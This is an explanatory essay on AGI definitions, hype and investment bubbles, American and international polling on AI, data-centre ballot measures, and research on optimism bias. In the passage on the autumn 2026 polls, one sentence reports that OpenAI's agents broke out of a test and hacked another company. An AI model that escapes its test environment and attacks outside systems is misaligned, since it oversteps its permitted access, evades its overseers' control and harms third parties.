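# Hype, investment bubbles and the appeal of optimistic stories about artificial general intelligence

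## The stories told about AGI, and what hype and bubbles are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Experts disagree about whether anyone has built it yet, and even more about what would follow. Some people expect it to make life much better, some expect it to kill everyone, and some think the claims greatly exaggerate a useful but fairly ordinary technology. These expectations influence how people invest and vote long before anyone can check them.

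In 2026, optimistic stories about AI seemed to appeal more to investors than to the American public. Pew Research Center (2026) found that far more American adults felt concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life. AI also appeared for the first time among Americans' ten greatest fears in a regular survey by Chapman University, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Yet AI shares drove the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, to a record in early October, before the steep fall described in The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026).

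Much of this puzzle comes from vague terms. "AGI" has several meanings, "fear" covers anything from unemployment to extinction, and "favouring" a story can mean believing it, reading about it or investing in it.

### What counts as AGI

Companies and researchers make the loose definition more precise in different ways. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used a labour-market test, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Caporal, 2026, *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*).

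*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, including reasoning, reading and writing, and storing long-term memories. Each ability counts for a tenth of the score, and the tests are adapted from ones psychologists give to people. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

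Those models are old now, so their scores are weak evidence about current AI. Hendrycks and colleagues also caution that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that their score does not directly predict automation. A system could score 100% and still earn its maker very little, while one with very poor memory could still replace a lot of paid work. So a psychologist and an investor can both predict "AGI" and mean different events.

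Some critics think no one-sentence definition of AGI can succeed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as walking, and that human thinking isn't general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" is not a fixed standard, because people differ enormously and there is no agreement on which tasks to include or how to add up the results. On this view, "human-level" is a "sociological comparison" and cannot support a theory.

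That is a serious complaint if you want to prove theorems about AGI. It matters less in ordinary talk, where many useful words, such as "recession" and "middle age", have imprecise boundaries. The imprecision becomes a problem when somebody announces that AGI has been achieved. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

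There was real evidence behind the excitement. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark where a system has to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. But concluding from either score that AGI had arrived requires a definition of AGI, and that was missing. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a hands-on account of a later model from Anthropic, defines AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and concludes that the model "almost" meets that definition. According to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the term once belonged to technical papers, and its meaning has slipped since.

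### Hope, doom and the ordinary technology

An optimistic narrative is a story in which advanced AI arrives and makes life much better. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, gave an example in July 2025: "I'm excited to build personal superintelligence for everyone in the world." Meta defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence. As Caporal notes, Zuckerberg's statement comes from an earnings release, so shareholders were among its first readers.

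In a doom narrative, advanced AI kills humanity or permanently takes away people's power to decide their own future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who co-founded an institute concerned with the dangers of AI, gave the best-known version: "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second." The Guardian put the line in a headline, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

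Doom can also come slowly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, discusses scenarios of "gradual disempowerment", in which AI takes over work, culture and government piece by piece until people can no longer get control back. (He thinks these scenarios unlikely as written, because they leave out the people who would fight back.)

Doom in this sense doesn't include losing a job or being cheated by a cloned voice, nor does it include most of what frightened people in the Chapman survey. The two AI fears in the top ten were harm to the political process and harm to the economy, and a person can have both without thinking about extinction.

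The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tell a different story, in which AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity. They contrast this with utopian and dystopian visions, which they say both tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). A normal technology in this sense can still have large effects. The journalist Derek Thompson, summarising their case, groups AI with electricity, the car and the internet, which all changed the world.

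People often confuse this with the blunter claim that AI is oversold and its products don't do what the sellers promise. Narayanan and Kapoor have complained about the confusion. Interest in their essay jumped after the release of GPT-5, which many users found disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call this jump strange and question how good someone's evidence was if one product update can change their view of where AI is heading.

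People who tell these stories are arguing about two separate questions: whether AI will do what its builders say it will, and whether the result will be good. Zuckerberg and Yudkowsky both expect machines that outthink people, but they disagree about what happens next. Those who see AI as a normal technology also expect it to work, but over a longer period and with consequences that depend on how people handle it. If AI is oversold, the outcome can still be bad, because a hospital that relies on a system that can't do the job will hurt patients.

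The public seems to understand that powerful AI would not necessarily be good. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Most also expected medical and scientific breakthroughs, and very few wanted development to stop altogether.

Investors are asking the narrower question of whether particular companies will earn enough from AI to justify their share prices. A person can believe, without contradiction, that AI will work, that it will make the world worse, and that Nvidia is a good buy.

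### What it means to favour a story

The claim that people "favour" hopeful stories about AGI could mean that they believe the stories, pay attention to them, or act on them. Writers often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

Attention is the easiest to measure and probably the most misleading. According to Freethink, a Guardian journalist reported in 2023 that the newspaper's piece on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its piece on best-case ones. The figure compares only two articles and comes from a post that its author later deleted, and the Freethink essay that repeats it is openly hostile to people who warn of doom. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure how many readers were convinced, since people read about dangers they don't expect to face, such as murder.

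People's actions also don't always reflect their beliefs about AI. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Someone can use a chatbot to write an email without holding any view about where the technology will end up. People can also act against the technology by voting. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, voters backed limits on data centres, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

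Someone can buy a share without believing the story, as long as they think other people will believe it for long enough to pay more.

It also matters who favours a story. The public, investors, and the leaders of companies and governments face different choices, although one person can belong to more than one of these groups (a worried teacher may own Nvidia shares through her pension). Polls usually give each person equal weight, while people influence market prices according to how much money they trade. One large fund buying AI shares can move their price more than a million anxious savers who own none, so a share index can reach a record while the public is frightened, without anyone being confused.

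Leaders' views are harder to judge because they speak to influence their audience. Hassabis, who now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, has acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). His forecast may still be sincere, but his tone is poor evidence of how sure he is.

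Caporal describes a count of AGI-related language in the documents that companies file with the American securities regulator. As one would expect, more companies described AGI as an opportunity than as a risk, but the numbers are tiny, at fourteen and six. Among 515 large listed companies, 437 mentioned AI in their 2026 annual reports, but only Meta mentioned AGI or superintelligence. Executives use these words much more freely in interviews and on social media.

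### Hype and bubbles

Hype means public claims about a technology that go well beyond the evidence available at the time, so a hyped claim can still turn out to be true. Hype can also be pessimistic. A confident date for human extinction can go as far beyond the evidence as a confident date for the cure of all disease, and both may rely on the same exaggerated account of what current systems can do. A claim like Huang's is hard to judge because, without a definition, nobody can say how far it went beyond the evidence.

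Hype concerns what people say, while a bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what expected future income justifies. A bubble lasts because buyers hope to sell for even more than they paid.

A bubble can form even when a technology does everything its admirers promised. Suppose a share pays $5 a year for ever and investors want a return of 5% a year. They will pay $100 for it, because $5 is 5% of $100. If AI immediately doubles the payment, the share is worth $200. If excited buyers push the price to $400, the share returns only 2.5% a year, and buying it makes sense only to someone who expects to sell it for more. When those buyers run out, the price falls back to $200, and the last people to buy lose half their money.

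So a bubble can form around something that works. A technology that visibly works may even be more prone to a bubble than a fraud is, since each good demonstration makes the next price rise look sensible. Thompson relays a similar point from Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard bubbles as a normal result of new technology.

Much of the loss comes from timing. If the doubled payment starts only after twenty years, the same share is worth about $138 today. An investor who pays $200 overpays by $62, despite being right about the technology, because the income arrives later than expected. Competition between AI companies can also pass most of the gain to their customers instead of their shareholders.

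Bubbles are hard to identify while they last because nobody can observe expected income directly. Even a crash doesn't prove there was a bubble. A share with a one-in-ten chance of being worth $1,000, and otherwise worth nothing, is worth $100 on average, so paying $100 for it is a reasonable gamble. But nine times out of ten the buyer loses everything, and from the outside that looks the same as a burst bubble.

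We can learn even less about AGI from a crash, because prices can fall for reasons unrelated to what machines can do. Accounts of the November 2026 fall mention inflation and tariffs (The Business Times), as well as export rules for chips and Huang's sudden departure from Nvidia (CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026)). Doubts about the enormous spending on data centres are more relevant, but they are mainly about profit. If customers were cancelling contracts because the systems couldn't do the work, the cancellations would be real evidence about capability, but one could learn from them without looking at a share price.

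A crash could still delay AGI by years. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, where customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. Investors who stop believing in AGI could likewise cause this delay by withholding money from the laboratories. A delay would not show that AGI is impossible, and it would not necessarily make AI safer. A fall in Nvidia's shares does not change how models already in use behave, and a laboratory short of cash might slow its most dangerous work or might just as easily lay off the people who check it.

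## What people in different countries say they expect from AI

American opinion polls mostly find more worry than hope about AI, which counts against the idea that people generally prefer hopeful stories about it. People in much of Asia and Latin America give more hopeful answers, though many of them are nervous too. Pollsters rarely ask about AGI itself, so nearly all of these answers concern AI as people know it now and are only indirect evidence of what anyone expects from smarter machines.

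### American opinion since 2021

Pew has asked Americans six times, in roughly the same way, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited, more concerned, or both equally. In its June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026). In November 2021, 37% were more concerned and 18% were more excited.

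Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, starting with a short definition and referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs" that learn human tasks such as recognising speech. This probably didn't matter much, because by December 2022 Pew had dropped the definition and still got almost the same answer (38% said they were more concerned). The figure jumped to 52% in the next survey, in summer 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since.

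The total stayed flat, but views changed within age groups. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of people aged 50 to 64 who are more concerned than excited falls from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Among under-30s, who were once the most excited group, it rises from 42% to 55%, about the same as among people their grandparents' age.

Gallup (2026) asked different questions and found a different trend. Americans' attitudes toward AI improved for two years, then became less favorable in 2026. So the level of worry is clearer than the trend since 2023.

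### The polls of autumn 2026

The autumn polls followed a bad summer for the industry's reputation. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, and a researcher at Anthropic had resigned with a warning that AI might wipe out humanity. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In it, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% said a positive one, while the rest were unsure or gave no answer. When asked about slowing AI development, 55% said it would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing.

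CBS News and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,051 people on 16–18 September and found more pessimism than optimism about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll for The Economist days later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". On 30 September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 53% of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expect it to do more good.

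An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 American adults, taken on 9–13 October, found that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Another poll of Americans, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC before the midterm elections, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

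Most of the worry was there before the frightening news. In February, 63% of the 5,119 adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) said AI was advancing too quickly. Quinnipiac's figures on harm had barely changed since March. Reuters/Ipsos did record a rise in negative views, from 36% in August to 39% in September, but a change that small could be due to chance.

Survey answers depend more on how a question is worded than on the month it is asked. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), the economist Max Roser compares five American surveys with random samples. He leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, because these can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Negative views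 outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but the margin varied enormously, largely because only some pollsters offered a middle answer.

| Survey | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Both equally, unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 38% |
| Pew Research Center, February | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
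| Reuters/Ipsos, September (The Straits Times) | Effect on society | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Effect on day-to-day life | 53% | 34% | 13% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October (The Pulse of NH) | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |

Someone who wants to show that Americans hate AI can quote Pew's June result, with nearly six worried people for each excited one. Someone who wants to show a divided country can quote ABC's. A rough comparison of Pew's February figures with ABC's suggests what happens to the people in the middle. To get from 16% positive to 42%, about 26 of the 44 points in the middle would have to move to "good". So people who feel torn may lean slightly towards AI when a pollster makes them choose. (The questions and dates differ, so this is only a guess.)

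Even with the most favorable wording, fewer than half of Americans called AI good for society, and only 2% called it "extremely" good. In the ABC poll, only 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, and 13% saw a big chance that it would create many new jobs, though both benefits are far smaller than what optimists promise.

### Worry and doom

*P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study by the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, seems to contradict all of this. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) Its abstract reports that most people disagree with doom statements and "instead hold more optimistic views toward AI". A March 2026 news report on the study was headlined "Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse".

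*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on data from June 2023, when Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 Americans through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. As an experiment, a randomly chosen group talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering the survey. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and they agreed somewhat more with positive statements. People who were lonelier, more neurotic or less at ease with technology tended to view AI less favourably.

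Roser leaves out samples like Prolific's, whose members sign themselves up and are probably more comfortable with computers than the average American. The study's finding about doom could still have been right at the time. Within two months of the study, Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. This is compatible with the finding, since people can worry about AI without expecting doom.

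It is less certain that most Americans would still reject predictions of doom. In a poll of 1,004 registered voters in early March 2026, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, and 47% were not, according to Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*. Quinnipiac found in September that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Yet in the ABC poll, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction.

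These numbers differ because it is much easier to say yes to Quinnipiac's question, which asked about concern that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. A person who puts the chance at 3% may well be concerned about that but wouldn't call it a high risk. Roser fairly takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk, but it doesn't mean that most of them expect it to happen.

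In the ABC poll, extinction also came well behind the other dangers. While 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, a third saw a high risk of extinction. That is still about as many as saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier (34%). When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

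Fear of AI taking over is not yet firmly partisan. In the Fox poll, Republicans and supporters of President Trump were among the most concerned that AI would take control. By October, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40% against 24%). The questions differed, and Trump had meanwhile called warnings about AI a "hoax", so it's hard to tell how much opinion changed.

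### Good for me, bad for society

In the ABC poll, 42% of Americans called AI good for society and 50% called it good for themselves. Other pollsters found a similar gap. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next twenty years, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. In Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, a November 2025 poll of 1,005 registered voters, 37% called AI good for society and half called it good in day-to-day life.

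This fits optimism bias, the tendency to rate one's own prospects as better than the evidence, or other people's prospects, would suggest. If half the people in a society gain from AI, it seems odd that so many think society loses.

But the gap could appear even if everyone judged perfectly. Suppose AI saves nine people an hour a week, and a tenth person loses her career because of it. The nine would truthfully say that AI had been good for them, and all ten could reasonably think it had done more harm than good overall. People can also believe that AI damages elections without thinking it harms them personally.

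Asking people about their own lives and other people's lives, rather than about "society", would be a better test of optimism bias. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* describes an April 2026 poll of 1,001 registered voters that came close to this. On "people's daily lives", 38% said AI hurts and 33% said it helps. On their own personal lives, 30% said it hurts and 26% said it helps. Voters were more likely to say AI made no difference to their own lives (43%) than to people's lives in general (28%). Optimism bias should reduce the harm people expect for themselves without reducing the benefits, but here both fell by about the same amount.

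In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. This 14-point gap appeared even though respondents weren't rating their own lives. So part of the difference between how people rate AI's effects on themselves and on society seems to come from thinking about one person instead of a whole country. Optimism bias may well add to it, but these polls can't show by how much.

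Personal use is another possible explanation. About half of American adults now use chatbots, according to Pew, and 30% of adults say chatbots help their productivity, while 5% say they hurt it. People may therefore judge AI's effect on themselves from their own experience with chatbots, and its effect on society from the news. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative. Among people who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves, the figure was 62%.

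That difference doesn't prove that using AI makes people like it, since people who dislike AI have a reason not to use it. The trend over time also fits this explanation poorly. An earlier edition of Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from March, found Americans using AI more while their views of it got worse. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI, yet they are the most likely to expect it to harm both society and themselves. Perhaps using AI shows people how a chatbot can help them now, but young people can also see how it might affect entry-level jobs.

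### Richer and poorer countries

Hope about AI is more common outside the United States. The market research company Ipsos surveys attitudes to AI every year for its AI Monitor. In the latest edition, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to be excited about AI products and to think that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Across all the countries, the number of people who say AI makes them excited is almost equal to the number who say it makes them nervous, and Ipsos notes that these are often the same people.

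The 2025 edition covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier. People in North American and European countries were generally less excited and more nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous.

People in poorer countries tend to be more optimistic about AI, but Singapore, one of the richest countries in the world, is also one of the most hopeful. In another comparison in the Stanford report, more than 60% of people in Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates, as did similar shares in Nigeria, Mexico and India. In the United States and Canada, about two-thirds expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Opinion also changes over time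 within countries. The share of Indians who were nervous about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while the share of Germans who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points between 2022 and 2025.

Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* observes that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks". An economic explanation is plausible, since a worker in a growing economy has more reason to expect a share of the gains. But the correlation is only between countries, and causation could run the other way if people who are excited about AI expect it to make their country richer.

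Trust in government could matter too. In the 2025 Ipsos data, 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while only 31% of Americans did, the lowest share of any country in the survey. People may fear a powerful technology less if they think somebody competent is in charge of it. Japan is an exception, since its people trust their government almost as little as Americans do but are much more hopeful about jobs. The answers also depend on the question. When Pew asked Americans in 2025 whether they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 44% said they did.

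Some of the difference between countries might arise because Ipsos asks people whether they agree with statements, and people in some countries agree more readily than people in others. This can't explain all of the difference, because Chinese and Indonesian respondents who agreed with everything would also have agreed that AI made them nervous.

Unrepresentative samples are a more serious problem. The Stanford report describes an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. More than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of North America and Europe. But the Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and well educated. In data on whole populations, AI use rises with national income, which also fits Gallup's finding that fearful rich countries have many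 daily users. The Melbourne researchers still found differences between countries after adjusting for age and education. That helps, but the adjustments may miss other ways in which a Nigerian office worker with a good internet connection differs from her neighbours.

### Experts and the public

People who work on AI are far more hopeful about it than the American public. In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, meaning people in the United States who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. The Stanford report shows that 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next twenty years. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. The two groups agreed only where both were pessimistic, such as on elections, where 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected a positive effect.

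Even on employment, the experts were hardly cheerful. While 64% of the public expected fewer jobs, so did 39% of experts, and only 19% of experts expected more. (By June 2026, the public figure had risen to 71%.)

The public also expects less of AI than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions about future events, asked both groups about AI's progress. Where they disagreed about what AI would be able to do, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. Many Americans seem to expect AI to be less capable than its builders hope and still bad for them, so their particular worry about AI doesn't come from expecting AGI sooner than experts do.

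Experts' greater knowledge of the technology doesn't settle who is right about its effects on schools or wages. They also chose to work on AI, presumably in part because they liked it, and many earn a good living from it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) raises this conflict of interest after a survey of 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. It found that 31% of practitioners thought companies should be allowed to train AI on copyrighted work without consent, compared with 4% of the public. The survey recruited through university mailing lists and social media, so the exact figures aren't reliable, but you'd expect practitioners to be more favorable because they benefit from the practice, while the public supplies the work.

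### The votes on data centres

Answering a poll costs nothing, so it's useful to look at what people do. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, the large buildings full of computers on which AI runs. They chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood in North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. (Totals differ between trackers. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, gives a count by the election website Ballotpedia for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured limits.)

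These were real decisions with large margins, but few people voted. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for a group that campaigns against the industry, count 265,967 votes on the local measures, of which 77% favoured restrictions (*The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*). The towns were also not a random sample of America. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so votes tended to happen where people had already organised against a project. The ABC poll, which found 66% of Americans opposed to new data centres, is a better guide to national opinion.

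Most of the arguments were about local issues. The most common measure, especially in the Midwest, limited how much electricity a data centre could draw, typically to 25 megawatts. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure placed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Keith Durkin, a professor in Ohio, where voters approved about half of the restrictions, told FOX 2 Detroit that residents across the state worried about electricity bills and the reliability of the grid (*How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026).

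None of this required an opinion about AGI. Data centres also run video streaming and social media, and a person can look forward to AI curing cancer without wanting a noisy data centre nearby. Someone who fears human extinction from AI might still vote for one because the town needs the tax revenue. A local limit may not reduce the total amount of computing, since the developer can try the next county.

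In the ABC poll, 66% of respondents opposed data centres in the country as a whole, and 72% opposed them in their own communities. This reverses the pattern for AI in general, where people rated its effect on themselves more favourably than its effect on society. Simple optimism about one's own life would not predict that reversal. It makes more sense if people are weighing what they personally get, which is some help with an email from a chatbot, but mostly noise and, they fear, a higher electricity bill from a data centre.

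## Why hopeful beliefs are easier to hold

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI worries them, but a worried person can still accept good news more easily than bad. She might immediately believe a report about new cancer drugs but look for reasons to doubt one about dangerous machines. A motivated belief is one that someone holds partly because it is pleasant or useful. Psychologists and economists have studied such beliefs for decades, but mostly beliefs about illness, crime and money, so it is hard to know how much of their work applies to AGI.

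### Good news and bad news

People keep encountering facts that should correct an optimism bias, so its persistence needs explaining. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, looked for an explanation while scanning the brains of 19 people. Participants estimated their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery. After each estimate, they saw the average chance for someone living in similar circumstances. In a second session they estimated all 80 again, and the researchers measured how far their estimates had moved towards the averages.

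In a made-up example, one person puts her risk of cancer at 40%, learns that the average is 30%, and lowers her estimate to 31%. Another starts at 10%, learns the same average, and raises her estimate only to 14%. The study's real participants were less extreme, but 15 of the 19 revised their estimates more after good news than after bad. For every ten points by which an estimate was wrong, participants revised it by roughly seven points when the news was good and three when it was bad. They remembered both kinds of figure equally well, so the difference wasn't due to forgetting the bad news.

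*A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah, Harris and colleagues, 2016) argues that the whole pattern is a statistical artifact. Part of the objection concerns what counts as bad news. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) rejects the objection but explains it with an example. A man thinks his own risk of robbery is 10% and a typical person's is 40%, then learns that a typical person's risk is 30%. The original method scores this as bad news because 30% is higher than 10%, although he has just found out that robbery is rarer than he thought. If he sensibly keeps his own estimate at 10%, the method counts this as a failure to learn.

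The other part is about rare events. If the true figure for some illness is 10%, a person who guesses too high can be wrong by up to 90 percentage points, while one who guesses too low can be wrong by only 10. This leaves more room to correct downwards, which is good news when the event is an illness, so people with no bias could look like optimists. The same arithmetic should make them look like pessimists about rare happy events, a prediction that Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* calls crucial. Shah and colleagues found this pessimistic pattern, and their five experiments gave no evidence of optimistic updating.

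Garrett and Sharot accept that the artifact can occur. They simulated a thousand experiments with random answers, and lists made up mostly of rare events produced a false bias every time. Lists balanced around 50% did so in only 5% of runs, about what chance would give. But they blame Shah's lists for the problem and say the original experiments avoided it or corrected for it. They also object that Shah's team invented the statistics for happy events, some of which, such as receiving a present at some point in your life, are so likely that nobody could revise upwards. As for the robbery problem, two earlier studies had asked people for both estimates, and the bias remained after the researchers reclassified the answers.

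Garrett and Sharot then ran a new version about ordinary events in the coming month, such as an argument with a relative. They took the true frequencies from a survey of 227 young Americans. This time people updated optimistically about pleasant and unpleasant events alike.

The dispute then moved to neutral events, such as buying laundry detergent. If people revise their estimates unevenly even for these, hope can't be the reason. Burton, Shah and colleagues reported in 2022 that they do. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed those data and found that the effect was clear in the first of four experiments but mostly absent from the others. They also found no such bias in a new sample of 100 people. However, they had not preregistered their analysis, and when they pooled Burton's data, several tests fell just short of the usual threshold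 for significance and one passed it easily. Both sides have mostly been testing their own theory, so Discover's suggestion that they run an experiment together still seems good.

A simpler way to look for optimism bias is to ask people to compare themselves with others, but this can also mislead when events are rare. If nine people have a 1% risk of some disease and a tenth has a 51% risk, the average is 6%, so nine of the ten can truthfully say that their risk is below average. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* reports several experiments that were meant to avoid this problem and found no sign of optimism.

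Studies that compare people's answers with the correct calculation provide better support. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes two experiments in which people received several rounds of accurate information about how they ranked on an intelligence test. The researchers paid them to report their beliefs truthfully and used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, to calculate how much each piece of news should have changed those beliefs. In both experiments, people changed their beliefs too little after bad news and came closer to the correct amount after good news. The bias disappeared when the ranks were random and so did not reflect people's ability.

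So people probably do learn more easily from good news about themselves than from bad news, though the effect is smaller than popular accounts suggest. It's less clear that this holds for dangers everyone shares. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked people about risks to the population as well as to themselves. The bias held up for personal risks, but people's prior beliefs could account for the uneven updating about population risks. Human extinction is hard to place in either category because it would happen to the person answering and to everyone else at once.

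### What a comforting belief costs

Economists use the term anticipatory utility for the pleasure or dread that people feel now when they think about the future. Someone who expects a good holiday enjoys the weeks before it, and someone who expects a painful operation dreads it for a month, even if the surgeon later cancels it.

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) propose a theory of why people hold hopeful beliefs. Economists usually assume that accurate beliefs serve people best because they lead to the best decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker point out that this follows only if thoughts about the future don't affect how people feel today. If they do, a hopeful person is happier now but makes worse decisions, which leave her worse off later. The "optimal" beliefs in their theory are the ones that give her the highest average well-being over her life, counting both effects.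 The theory treats this balancing as automatic and assumes that people don't know their beliefs are biased.

Their main result is that a small dose of optimism is nearly free. A simplified example, which is an illustration and not their own model, makes this easier to see. Call the true risk of some disaster *p* and the risk that a person believes in *q*. Dread costs her *Dq*, so it grows in proportion to the risk she believes in. Being wrong costs her *K*(*q* − *p*)², because bad decisions get worse quickly as her belief moves away from the truth. Her total cost is

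*Dq* + *K*(*q* − *p*)²

Let the true risk be 20%, with *D* = 1 and *K* = 10. If she shaves one percentage point off her belief, she saves 0.01 in dread and pays only 0.001 for the error. Shaving off two points doubles the saving but quadruples the price. She does best where one more step would cost as much as it saves, which is at

*q* = *p* − *D*/(2*K*)

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here that means believing in a risk of 15%.

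| Cost of being wrong (*K*) | Belief (*q*) | Dread | Cost of error | Total cost | Total cost if she believes the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.5% | 0.195 | 0.0025 | 0.1975 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

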